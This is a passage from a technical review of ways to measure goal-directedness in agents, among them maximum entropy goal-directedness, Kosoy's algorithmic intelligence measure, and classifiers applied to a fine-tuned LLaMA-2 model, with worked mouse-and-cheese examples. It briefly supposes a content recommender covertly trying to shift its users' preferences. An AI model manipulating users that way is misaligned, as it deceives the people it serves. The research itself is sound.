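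Xu and Rivera concluded that their classifiers weren't measuring Wentworth's kind of coherence and were probably responding to how often a driver stayed put. The ratings hardly changed when they altered all of a driver's actions but preserved where it stayed put. This counts against the classifiers, because a classifier that relies on such a habit may separate two training sets but fail to recognise goals elsewhere. Xu and Rivera describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

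They also applied the idea to a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, giving feedback on every token to imitate uniform rewards, or on only one or ten random tokens to imitate sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could correctly rank copies fine-tuned on a second set of problems by how many tokens had received feedback (one, ten or all). In a preliminary test, it also labelled a model trained by *direct preference optimisation*, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparsely trained with about 66% accuracy.

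The classifier seems to detect something about how a model was trained. But feedback on fewer tokens needn't make a model pursue anything, and Xu and Rivera concede that they cannot independently check which models are goal-directed. They tested only one type of model, so the classifier may have learned to detect side effects of their fine-tuning procedure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that even a reliable detector of goal-directedness would have to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain number of minutes. They think behavioural tests face the same difficulty.

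## Goal-directedness as predictive power

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's predictive test into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is how much a goal improves predictions of an agent's actions over random guessing. Orseau and colleagues also judge a goal by its predictions, but they compare them with those of mechanical rules.

### How to calculate the score

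The calculation starts from a *causal Bayesian network*. This is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For a mouse that sees the cheese and takes one step, the variables are the position of the cheese, the step, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the decision variables and the target variables. The decision here is the step, and the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese. The inputs to a decision are the variables with arrows into it, in this case the position of the cheese.
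2. Choose a utility function over the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains exactly that much.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each action.
5. Subtract the score of a uniform guess.

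Step 3 supplies a model for every level of competence because an ideal cheese-seeker has a probability of 0 of stepping the wrong way. If that were the only model, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese. Many policies have the same level of competence. For example, a mouse has an expected utility of 0.6 if it steps towards the cheese 80% of the time whichever side the cheese is on, but also if it does so 100% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The *principle of maximum entropy* selects the first policy because it is more random. Choosing the second would add the assumption that the mouse is better on the left, which doesn't follow from wanting cheese.

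The formula is

MEG(π, U) = max E_π[Σ (log π′(a | x) − log(1/n))],

where the maximum is over all the policies π′ from step 3 and the sum is over the agent's decisions. In each decision, a is the action the agent takes, x is its input, and n is the number of available actions. E_π is the average over what the actual policy π does. The result is in nats.

When there is a single decision, the policies π′ have the *softmax* form

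π_β(a | x) = exp(β · Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, b)), summed over all available actions b,

where Q(x, a) is the expected utility of action a given x. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the better actions become more likely, until at infinity only the best remain. A negative β favours the worse actions. Suppose an agent can choose between three pieces of cheese worth 1, 0.9 and 0. With β = 5, the model gives them probabilities of 62%, 37.6% and 0.4%, so it expects cheap mistakes far more often than expensive ones. Orseau and colleagues' error rate makes all mistakes equally likely.

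If the mouse steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that step a probability of 0.8, so exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8 and β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always steps towards the cheese, a model with infinite β predicts every step perfectly, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

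### The score and competence

The score climbs slowly at first and then steeply:

| Steps towards the cheese | Expected utility | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |

The mouse that errs one time in five is 60% of the way from random to ideal performance, but it has only 28% of the maximum MEG.

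The mouse that always follows a smell gets the cheese as often as the erring mouse, because the smell correctly indicates where the cheese is 80% of the time. However, it decides based on the smell, not the position of the cheese. Given the smell, a step towards it has an expected utility of 0.6 and a step away from it has −0.6. The mouse always takes the better action, so a model with infinite β predicts its steps perfectly, and the mouse scores 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the erring mouse. Its failures come from the smell's unreliability, which is part of the environment in the causal model.

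A mouse whose leg slips one time in five also scores 0.69 if the decision variable is the command its brain sends to the leg, but 0.19 if the decision variable is the step itself. The smelling mouse's score also drops to 0.19 if the observer leaves the smell out of the diagram and draws an arrow straight from the cheese to the step.

Everitt and colleagues criticise the measure for equating goal-directedness with task performance. It does equate them within a single causal model with a known utility function. The logarithm of the softmax is β times the action's expected utility, minus a term that is the same for every action. Its average over the agent's behaviour therefore depends on the policy only through the policy's expected utility. So the mouse that never errs on the left but often errs on the right scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that errs equally often on both sides. The first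 mouse's steps are easier to predict, but the extra regularity is unrelated to getting cheese.

The criticism fails when comparing agents with different inputs, as the smelling mouse shows. MEG depends on how an agent's results compare with those its inputs and actions allow, but it does not adjust for limits on thinking. If the seeing mouse errs because its brain can do no better, it still scores 0.19, whereas Everitt and colleagues' own measure would give it a perfect 1.

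A high score also doesn't imply success. A mouse that always steps away from the cheese scores 0.69, with β at minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a policy's results are to be accidental, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. They mention that the score could be made negative for policies that do worse than random action, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. The sign of β shows whether an agent pursues an outcome or avoids it.

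### Properties of the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if one adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except zero. These changes can alter the policies' expected utilities, but policies that had equal expected utility still do, so the most random policy in each such group stays the same. If getting the cheese is worth +2 and missing it −2, the erring mouse's β halves to 0.35 and its score is still 0.19.

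This improves on *maximum causal entropy*, the technique from inverse reinforcement learning that it builds on. Researchers often plug a utility function into that technique's softmax without fitting β. A mouse that always gets the cheese then has an average log probability of −0.13 if the utilities are ±1 and −0.018 if they are ±2. The mouse appears more strongly directed at the cheese with the larger utilities only because the observer changed the units.

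The score is never negative, because the uniform policy is always one of the candidates. Its upper limit is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. The limit is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and 6.9 for ten such choices. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A longer task can provide more of this evidence. At 0.19 nats per step, 20 steps by the erring mouse typically favour the cheese-seeking model by about 47 to 1. Raw scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

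If the decision has no causal influence on the variables in the utility function, the score is 0. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the only candidate is the uniform policy, which is also the baseline for comparing predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They accept that the mouse scores 0 but point out that this is also the highest possible score there. In their view, this makes all behaviours equally directed at cheese and doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right on the second point, which fits the interpretation of the score as evidence. When nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, its steps carry no information about whether it wants any.

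Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether the theorem covers this case depends on how one formalises "influence". However influence is formalised, every policy scores 0 as long as utility depends only on being swallowed, because all policies then have the same expected utility. This holds even if the diagram contains an arrow from the mouse's step to the outcome.

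Another theorem concerns *mediating variables*, which lie between the decision and the target. If the decision gives no further information about the target once the mediators' values are known, the agent's score for the mediators is at least as high as its score for the target, when each score allows any utility function over the variables in question. For example, suppose a mouse will be well fed tomorrow with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.3 if it doesn't. Valuing a well-fed tomorrow at 1 and a hungry one at 0 then gives every policy the same expected utility as valuing the cheese at 0.9 and its absence at 0.3. Any utility function over the target can be converted in this way into one over the mediators that predicts the agent's behaviour equally well.

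MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow, so an observer needn't look arbitrarily far ahead. This holds only if the mediators that make up "tomorrow" include everything through which the agent's decision is linked to next week. Suppose that half the cheese is mouldy and that the mouse can see which half. It takes fresh cheese, which nourishes it, and leaves mouldy cheese, which would poison it. It scores 0.69 for its health but 0 for getting cheese, since it steps towards the cheese only half the time. The theorem doesn't apply because the mould affects both the mouse's step and its health. If the observer adds the mould to the mediators, the score for them is again 0.69.

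### Finding the rationality parameter and the goal

In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which states the agent can reach later. The policies π′ keep their softmax form, but Q must include the future. MacDermott and colleagues calculate it by working backwards from the last step, with

Q_β(s, a) = E[u + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_β(s′, b))], summed over the actions b available in the next state s′,

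where u is the immediate utility. The logarithm replaces the value of the best next action, which the ordinary calculation would use. If the next state offers two actions worth 1 and 0, it comes to 1.31 for β = 1 and to almost exactly 1 for β = 10. It can exceed the value of the best action because the procedure looks for the most random policy over the whole run, so a state with several tolerable options is preferable to one with a single good option.

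When the utility function is known, the algorithm only has to find β. It starts with some value, calculates the softmax policy and compares its expected utility with that of the actual policy. It raises β if the actual policy does better and lowers it if worse. For the erring mouse, if β starts at 0 and changes by the full difference at each step, it takes the values 0.6, 0.66 and 0.68 as it approaches 0.69. The score has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score still converges to 0.69.

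Often the observer doesn't know the goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases, they define MEG as the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class, such as all functions of the target variables. For the single step towards cheese, there are effectively three such functions, since the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. The score is again 0.19.

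For larger problems, a neural network assigns a utility to each state, and its parameters are adjusted together with β until predictions stop improving. This search may miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

### Tests in a windy grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its action would. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

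In one experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and otherwise followed an optimal policy:

| ε | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall to nearly zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. The large difference between them at ε = 0.1 is more surprising. A likely reason is that a few random steps beside the cliff lose the agent a lot of utility, so it does about as well as a much more random agent that avoids the edge. The neural network can learn a utility function with a smaller penalty for falling, under which the same steps look much more purposeful.

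The other experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, and measured an optimal policy for each size:

| Goal squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

An easier goal generally gets a lower score because more policies achieve it, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. Suppose a mouse can step to any of four squares and always steps to the left one. If only that square has cheese, assuming the mouse wants cheese predicts the step perfectly, and the mouse scores log 4 = 1.39. If two squares have cheese, the most random successful policy chooses evenly between them, so it gives the actual step a probability of ½ and the score falls to 0.69. With cheese on three squares the score is 0.29, and with cheese on all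 four it is 0. In this example the score equals Yudkowsky's optimisation power, converted from bits to nats.

The example also shows why the unknown-utility score stays high. The observer can replace "get cheese" with "get the cheese on the left", which predicts the step perfectly however many other squares have cheese. MacDermott and colleagues found the same in CliffWorld. Even with four goal squares, the optimal policy consistently headed for the nearer ones, so a narrower goal described it better than the reward it was designed to maximise. An observer using the unknown-utility score may therefore credit an agent with a more specific goal than its designer gave it.

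The known-utility score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal grows from three squares to four, although MacDermott and colleagues describe it as decreasing as the task gets easier. Enlarging the goal also changes which policy is optimal, so the counting argument doesn't imply that the score falls at every step. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. The network probably didn't find the best utility function, since the best one in a class that includes the true reward would score at least as high as the true reward.

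### What the observer has to choose

The score depends heavily on the choice of target variables. If these include the agent's own actions, the trivial construction applies again and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. They exclude actions from the target variables, but this helps only if the remaining variables don't reveal the actions. For example, a mouse that always steps left scores 0 when the target is cheese, but 0.69 when the target is the square where it ends up. The rule "step left" predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well, but MEG has no penalty for attributing a goal where a mechanical rule would do.

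A highly goal-directed system can also look random if the observer leaves a relevant variable out of the target. Suppose a robot is told "left" or "right" equally often and always obeys. It scores 0 if the target is only its final position, because it ends up on each side half the time. If the target also includes the instruction, it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The score can also depend on whether the observer describes the target in two broad categories or many fine ones.

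The causal diagram may be hard to draw when there are several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that smell the same cheese, each observing the other's move while choosing its own. The arrows then form a loop, which a causal Bayesian network doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways to handle such loops, but they require an assumption about whether the mice cooperate or compete, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The objection is weaker when scoring a single mouse while the other's policy is fixed, since the other mouse can then be treated as part of the environment. It is more serious if each mouse keeps adapting to what it expects the other to do.

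### Where the agent goes and what can be computed

MEG averages over the situations that the agent's own policy leads to. Two policies may agree in every room of a maze except the first, where one turns left and the other right. They then spend their time in different parts of the maze, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the policies' scores can differ by any amount. The average may also fail to distinguish a real goal from one that accompanies it. If a mouse's cheese always lies on a yellow square, "reach the cheese" and "reach the yellow square" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well until someone moves the cheese. Tests by intervention make such changes to tell the goals apart.

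The algorithms need access to the environment, but not an explicit causal diagram. A record of past behaviour isn't enough, because measuring how the softmax policies would perform requires running them in the environment. Running them is easy in a simulation but may be impossible for a system already operating among people.

The score can be estimated from recorded runs without knowing the agent's policy, but the environment must still be known. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but fitting β to the same runs biases the estimate upwards. For example, a mouse that steps at random has a true score of 0. If it happens to step towards the cheese in 18 of 30 runs, its estimated score is 0.02. It gets the same estimate for 12 of 30, and only an even split gives 0. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, but it matters when the true score is small.

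MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal laptop and warn that the calculation may be intractable in problems with many dimensions. Arghal and colleagues (2026) discuss MEG but compare their language model's moves directly with an optimal policy that chooses evenly among the best moves. This takes less computation because it needs only one reference policy, but it doesn't test whether the model's mistakes are those of a less competent agent with the same goal. MEG uses a range of softmax policies to test for this.

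## Intelligence as the gap between a policy's complexity and its goal's

MEG doesn't penalise complicated goals, so an observer who allows enough of them can give any deterministic policy the maximum score. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that subtracts the complexity of the goal. A policy has high *goal-directed intelligence* if its goal and beliefs are simple to state but no simple policy does as well. Kosoy wanted to know whether an observer can tell from behaviour alone that a policy is goal-directed, and what its goals are.

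### Why length alone seems to fail

The simplest condition is that the policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior. The prior represents the agent's beliefs as a weighted mixture of the environments it might be in. Every policy meets this condition, because we can choose a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does, or a prior that gives enough weight to environments where doing anything else leads to disaster.

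A limit on description length would exclude such contrived explanations, but any particular limit, such as 100 bits, would be arbitrary because lengths depend on the reference machine. A constant shift between machines matters less when comparing quantities whose difference can grow without limit. Kosoy therefore looked for policies that are much more complex than their goal and prior together. For such a policy, the intentional stance gives a far shorter description than a list of its actions.

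A large gap seems impossible if complexity means only description length. If the utility function takes 40 bits to describe and the prior takes 60, then "the best policy for this utility function and this prior" describes the policy in 100 bits plus a constant. An optimal policy is therefore never much more complex than its goal and prior together, however intricate its behaviour.

Kosoy's first solution was to measure complexity by a program's running time as well as its length. A short program can check whether a chess game is won. A short program can also find the best move by trying every continuation, but it takes much longer to run. Under this measure, a good policy can be far more complex than its goal.

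### The price of computation

Kosoy represents a policy as an automaton with finitely many internal states. At each step, a logical circuit takes the current state and an observation, and produces an action and the next state. A program prints the circuit. Running the program is like training a system, and running the circuit is like using the trained system. Five resources count towards the complexity:

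| Resource | How Kosoy measures it |
|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program |
| Computation time | Size of the circuit |
| Computation space | Depth of the circuit or logarithm of the number of states, whichever is larger |
| Precomputation time | Time the program takes to print the circuit |
| Precomputation space | Memory the program needs to do so |

The total, C, is a weighted sum of these, using the logarithms of the two times. Each bit of program length has a weight of 1.

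Because time is measured by its logarithm, searching for an answer can add about as much to a policy's complexity as storing it. Suppose an agent has to open a lock with a 40-bit code. Storing the code makes its program about 40 bits longer. Trying every code takes up to 2⁴⁰ attempts, about a trillion, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 40. If the weight on time is also 1, the two methods add about the same amount.

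The complexity of a utility function, C(U), covers a discount factor and two circuits. One circuit tracks whatever the goal depends on, such as how much cheese the mouse has eaten, and the other turns this into a reward.

For the prior, Kosoy starts from a reference prior, ζ₀, which gives each environment a weight proportional to 2^(−C). The cost of any other prior ζ is the *relative entropy* D(ζ₀‖ζ). For each environment, one takes the logarithm of its weight under ζ₀ divided by its weight under ζ, and then averages these logarithms using the weights from ζ₀. Suppose ζ₀ gives two environments a weight of ½ each. A prior that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 costs

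½ · log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ · log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits.

A prior that gives the second environment no weight at all has an infinite cost.

### The definition

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

"At least as well" means that the expected utility of π′ under ζ is no lower than that of π.

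Suppose the utility function has a complexity of 40 bits, the prior has 60, and the simplest policy that does as well as π has 500. Then g is 500 − 40 − 60 = 400. The agent's own program may be much longer than 500 bits, but the unnecessary length doesn't raise g. If the simplest policy that did as well had only 300 bits, g would be 200. With the goal and prior fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with policies as the possible outcomes, each weighted by 2^(−C).

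If no finite automaton does as well as π, g is infinite and Kosoy calls π *perfectly goal-directed*. Such a policy must be optimal, because if another policy did better, some automaton would approximate it closely enough to beat π.

Kosoy argues that nobody can inflate the score by encoding the policy in the utility function or the prior, because the encoding would be as complex as the policy. This is right for the utility function, since one that encodes the policy also has a complexity of about 500, which leaves no gap.

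The formula as written has a loophole in how it treats the prior, because relative entropy stops a prior from excluding environments but hardly penalises adding a complicated threat. Consider an environment that shows the agent a random number between 1 and 1,000 at each step and sends it to hell if its action doesn't match that number's entry in a table of a thousand coin tosses. A prior could give this trap all but a millionth of its weight and leave the rest to ζ₀. That prior's relative entropy is at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Every policy that does as well has to contain the whole table, so an agent that merely follows the coin tosses can score nearly 1,000.

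### Policies wrapped as rewards

A reader raised the trivial construction as an objection. Wrapping a deterministic policy as a reward function takes only a short piece of code, and the reader asked whether Kosoy relied on this small overhead to separate goal-directed policies from others.

Kosoy replied that the overhead has to be "substantially negative", meaning that the goal must be much simpler than the policy. The reader objected that one can always recover the policy from the wrapped reward, so the policy can never be much more complex than that reward. Kosoy agreed, but pointed out that this holds only for the contrived reward. In the example above, the wrapped reward gives a gap of about zero, while the 40-bit utility function gives a gap of 400. The definition requires only one explanation with a large gap, so a contrived explanation does not make a policy unintelligent unless all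 its explanations are contrived.

The measure also deals with some of the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann used to show that simplicity can't identify an agent's reward. Suppose an observer says that an animal hates food and usually fails to avoid it. The animal does badly by that goal, so a trivial policy such as "stand still" does at least as well. The simplest equally good policy then takes only a few bits to describe, fewer than the goal and the prior, and the gap is negative. Armstrong and Mindermann looked for the shortest complete description of the behaviour, whereas Kosoy looks for a simple goal that only complex policies can achieve as well as the agent does.

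### The version without resource limits

Kosoy later noticed that the definition also works with plain Kolmogorov complexity, K, in place of C. The reference prior is then the universal prior. The argument that a gap was impossible had assumed that a program can find the best policy for a given utility function and prior. No program can do this exactly for the universal prior, which is uncomputable even though it is a mixture of computable hypotheses.

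To weight its hypotheses correctly, an agent would have to know which programs halt with an output and which run forever. It can find out some of this by running the programs and waiting, but the time needed to settle the question for all k-bit programs grows faster than any computable function of k. Beyond some point, the agent's own program has to store facts about which programs halt, which makes it longer. Policies that come ever closer to the optimum can therefore need ever longer programs. If no computable policy does as well as AIXI for some utility function, AIXI's g is infinite.

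Kosoy claims that changing the reference machine shifts g by at most a constant, whereas it can change universal intelligence radically. A perfectly goal-directed policy has infinite g, which a finite shift cannot make finite, so it remains perfectly goal-directed on every reference machine.

For finite scores, the size of the constant matters. Suppose changing the machine alters each program length by at most 20 bits. The length of the shortest policy and the joint length of the goal and prior can each change by up to 20 bits, so g can change by up to 40. Two policies that score 450 and 400 on one machine could then be ranked the other way round on another. Since an interpreter between two practical programming languages can take tens of thousands of bits, only very large differences in g give a ranking that holds on every machine people might reasonably choose.

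### A ceiling on the score

Every policy does at least as well as itself. Putting π in place of π′ in the definition therefore gives

g ≤ K(π) − (cost of the goal and prior) ≤ K(π).

The same argument works with C in place of K. A policy whose shortest program has 50 bits can't score more than 50, whatever it achieves. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

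The ceiling is a problem for short programs that plan well. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023), a later account of her research programme, described a computable approximation of AIXI with a number n that sets how thoroughly it searches. Suppose the general planning routine takes 300 bits, the utility function 40 and the number n 20. The policy's complexity is then at most 360 bits, so its g for this utility function is at most 320. With a few more bits, the program can specify an n too large to write out. The agent then plans far better, but its ceiling rises by only those few bits.

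A short planner also limits the score of every agent it can match. A chess program that searches every continuation does at least as well against a perfect opponent as any other player. If the program's shortest version takes 2,000 bits, no player can score more than 2,000 for the goal of beating that opponent, even a player whose neural network takes up a billion bytes. In the version of the measure without resource limits, very high scores therefore require goals for which even unlimited search isn't enough. The reader found it odd that the measure might work only because of programs that run absurdly long before halting.

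Kosoy answered that she was well aware of the problem and regarded the version without resource limits as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count the computation used. How much this helps depends on the weight given to computation. A search of 10⁵⁰ steps has a base-2 logarithm of about 166, so giving that logarithm a weight of 1 raises the 2,000-bit ceiling by only 8%, while a weight of 100 adds about 16,600 bits. Kosoy thinks raising the weights can lower an agent's g by at most a constant, which fits the intuition that an agent that is clever when computation counts for little is still clever when it counts for a lot.

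The upper limit on the score is especially low for simple tasks. If utility depends on only a fixed number of steps, a finite table of actions is optimal, and the table's length limits the score of every policy with that goal. The mouse that takes one step has four deterministic policies, each describable in a few bits. Its g is therefore close to zero even if it always gets the cheese, although the same behaviour has the maximum MEG for a single step.

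### Chance, levels and well-defined goals

Kosoy listed several conjectures and open problems about the measure. One conjecture is that random processes rarely produce intelligent policies. More precisely, she conjectured that the average g of the policies a random process produces is at most a constant multiple of the complexity of the process. For example, filling a table of a million actions by tossing coins almost certainly gives a policy of about a million bits, so the ceiling allows a high score. But the process has a very short description, so the conjecture implies that the average score is low. The trap with the thousand coin tosses contradicts the conjecture for her original formula, read literally, because it gives almost every table filled this way a high score.

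Another problem is to find a hierarchy of intelligence levels, an increasing sequence of numbers such that some policy has a g between each number and the next. Without such a result, g might jump from low values to enormous ones and be useless for comparing agents in between. Kosoy also asked how hard it is to compute g for a given policy and to produce a policy with a given g.

Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals. Specifically, if two pairs of a utility function and a prior both give the same policy a very high g, then the best policy for one pair is almost the best for the other. If true, this would count against Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that an observer can't work out preferences from behaviour without further assumptions. Kosoy later remarked that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work.

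One critic objected that two different utility functions could have the same optimal policy even if the conjecture held. Kosoy replied that she aimed to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't require identifying the utility function. Copying an optimal agent achieves this trivially. The interesting case is an agent that does as well as its limited computing power allows, because an assistant with more power should pursue the same goal better.

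### Later versions

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the measure the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure* (ADAM). The new definition is

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. The supremum is the smallest number that no pair of U and M exceeds. M is a universal machine, and the agent's beliefs are the universal prior for that machine. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes U and M together, so anything they share counts only once. A separate, fixed machine measures all the lengths.

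This closes the loophole in the original formula. An observer may still attribute a dogmatic prior to the agent, but the description of M must then include the policy that prior enforces. For the table of a thousand coin tosses, that adds about a thousand bits, which cancels the gain.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy also considers replacing the length of the shortest equally good policy with a measure of how unlikely it is to do as well by chance. This measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a universal prior over policies does at least as well as π. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the measure is 10 bits. Kosoy doesn't know whether this variant always agrees with the main definition up to a constant.

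The variant depends on giving policies unequal probabilities. Someone discussing a related formula pointed out that if all policies were equally likely, a long enough record of a person's actions would be so improbable that the best explanation would be that the person's goal is to act exactly as a copy of their brain would. Under a universal prior, a policy that can be described in N bits has a probability of roughly 2^(−N) or more, however many actions it takes, so there is no advantage in explaining the actions by a goal that spells out the policy.

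To infer an agent's goal, Kosoy first assumes the prior is known and looks for the utility function with the largest gap. She expects the answer to be stable only for highly intelligent agents, since there is no canonical way to attribute a utility function to a rock. She conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, then around any history one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

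Readers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* showed that this is false. If AIXI never takes a certain action, setting the utility of everything after that action to zero gives it no reason to start. In Go, rating one bizarre losing position at −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Another reader constructed two utility functions that are not equivalent in Kosoy's sense, even though always taking the same action is optimal for both. That policy is simple enough that its g is low, so the example doesn't settle whether some form of the conjecture holds for policies with infinite g. The reader suspected that it would fail there too.

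One reader also asked whether squaring the utilities would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, since it keeps their order. Kosoy said no, because squaring changes expected values. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain utility of 0.6 and an even chance of 0 or 1. The certain option has the higher expected utility, 0.6 compared with 0.5. After squaring, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.5 compared with 0.36.

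Kosoy wants to use such inferences to build an AI that works out a person's goals and pursues them more effectively than the person can. She acknowledges that the goal may be exactly recoverable only when g is infinite, in which case the agent is already optimal and needs no help. When g is finite, errors in the inferred goal may outweigh the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She suggests giving the AI better computing hardware, but whether the benefit would then outweigh the errors is an open question.

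*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, gives a related version of g for agents that reason about which computations the physical universe carries out, including their own. This version applies to a program running somewhere in the universe, so it depends on the agent's source code as well as its policy. Kosoy thought this difference might be minor, because the code mainly serves to locate the agent. But if the agent can run calculations on its own computer, its policy also covers which calculations it runs, so the measure no longer depends only on outward behaviour.

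### Goals as short descriptions

Campolo (2020), in *Goals and short descriptions*, also used program length to separate agents with goals from those without, but looked for policies with short descriptions. In a maze of 10 × 10 squares with four possible moves, a table that lists a move for every square takes 200 bits. In a maze of 100 × 100 squares it takes 20,000 bits, and most such tables have no shorter description. But suppose reinforcement learning produces the policy, using a small penalty on every square and a reward of 1 at the exit. The training procedure and the reward rule then describe the policy completely once the maze is given, and their length doesn't grow with the maze.

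The comparison across environments is essential because two programs can behave identically in one environment and differently in another. Shah described two programs that play noughts and crosses equally well, one by searching possible continuations and the other by looking up each move in a table. Under the standard rules they follow the same policy, so the shortest description of their policy is also the same. If the winning condition changes, the program that searches still finds good moves, but the one that uses the table doesn't.

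Campolo recognised that a short description doesn't show how strongly an agent pursues its goal. One agent might always choose the best option, while another chooses at random from the top few per cent. The second agent's description is hardly longer, and both have more or less the same goal, but the second pursues it less single-mindedly.

Readers asked what the definition requires to be short. In one reader's made-up example, a rule that recognises checkmate takes 100 bytes, the program that trains a chess-playing network takes 50,000, and the finished network takes a billion. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because running the training program reproduces it. That run might take a year of computing, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores but Kosoy's measure of precomputation time would include.

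Another reader objected that "always choose action A" has an extremely short description but isn't goal-directed. Campolo agreed, because such an agent does nothing to ensure it can still choose A if something goes wrong. Another commenter suggested excluding goals that concern only the agent's own output, which Campolo thought would help here. Kosoy's measure doesn't need this exclusion, because a policy that takes only a few bits to describe can't score more than a few bits. But the same limit applies to a short program that searches any maze for the exit, which Campolo would count as clearly goal-directed. Kosoy's measure can separate the two policies by a wide margin only if it penalizes computation heavily enough for the search to incur a large penalty.

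## Evidence from interventions and internal mechanisms

Systems that behave identically in one setting may behave differently in another, as Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs do. An observer can tell them apart by changing the setting or by reading the code. Theorists disagree about whether the code can make a system goal-directed or only helps predict what the system will do.

### Behaviour or structure

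Shimi, who proposed focus, holds that goal-directedness depends only on a system's complete behaviour, meaning everything it would do in every possible environment. Two systems that would always act alike are therefore equally goal-directed, even if one plans and the other looks up its actions in an enormous table. Nobody can observe complete behaviour, so in practice researchers have to examine source code or brains. Shimi considers this a way to work out how goal-directed a system is, but thinks the definition shouldn't mention internal mechanisms.

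Shimi originally argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour, because people ask about it to predict whether an AI system will be safe and competitive, and those properties depend only on behaviour. A critic replied that knowing someone is angry helps to predict a fight, but anger is still an internal state, and an equally angry person who is tired may go to bed instead. Another critic added that goals cause behaviour, so a definition of goals can include features that the behaviour doesn't reveal. Shimi conceded that the argument probably fails but kept the conclusion that systems with the same behaviour should count as equally goal-directed.

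The test case is a lookup table that copies a planner's behaviour. With four possible observations per step, the table needs an entry for each of about a trillion sequences of 20 observations. One critic argued that two generally intelligent systems couldn't behave alike in every situation without thinking in much the same way, so an imaginary infinite table shouldn't shape the concept of intelligence.

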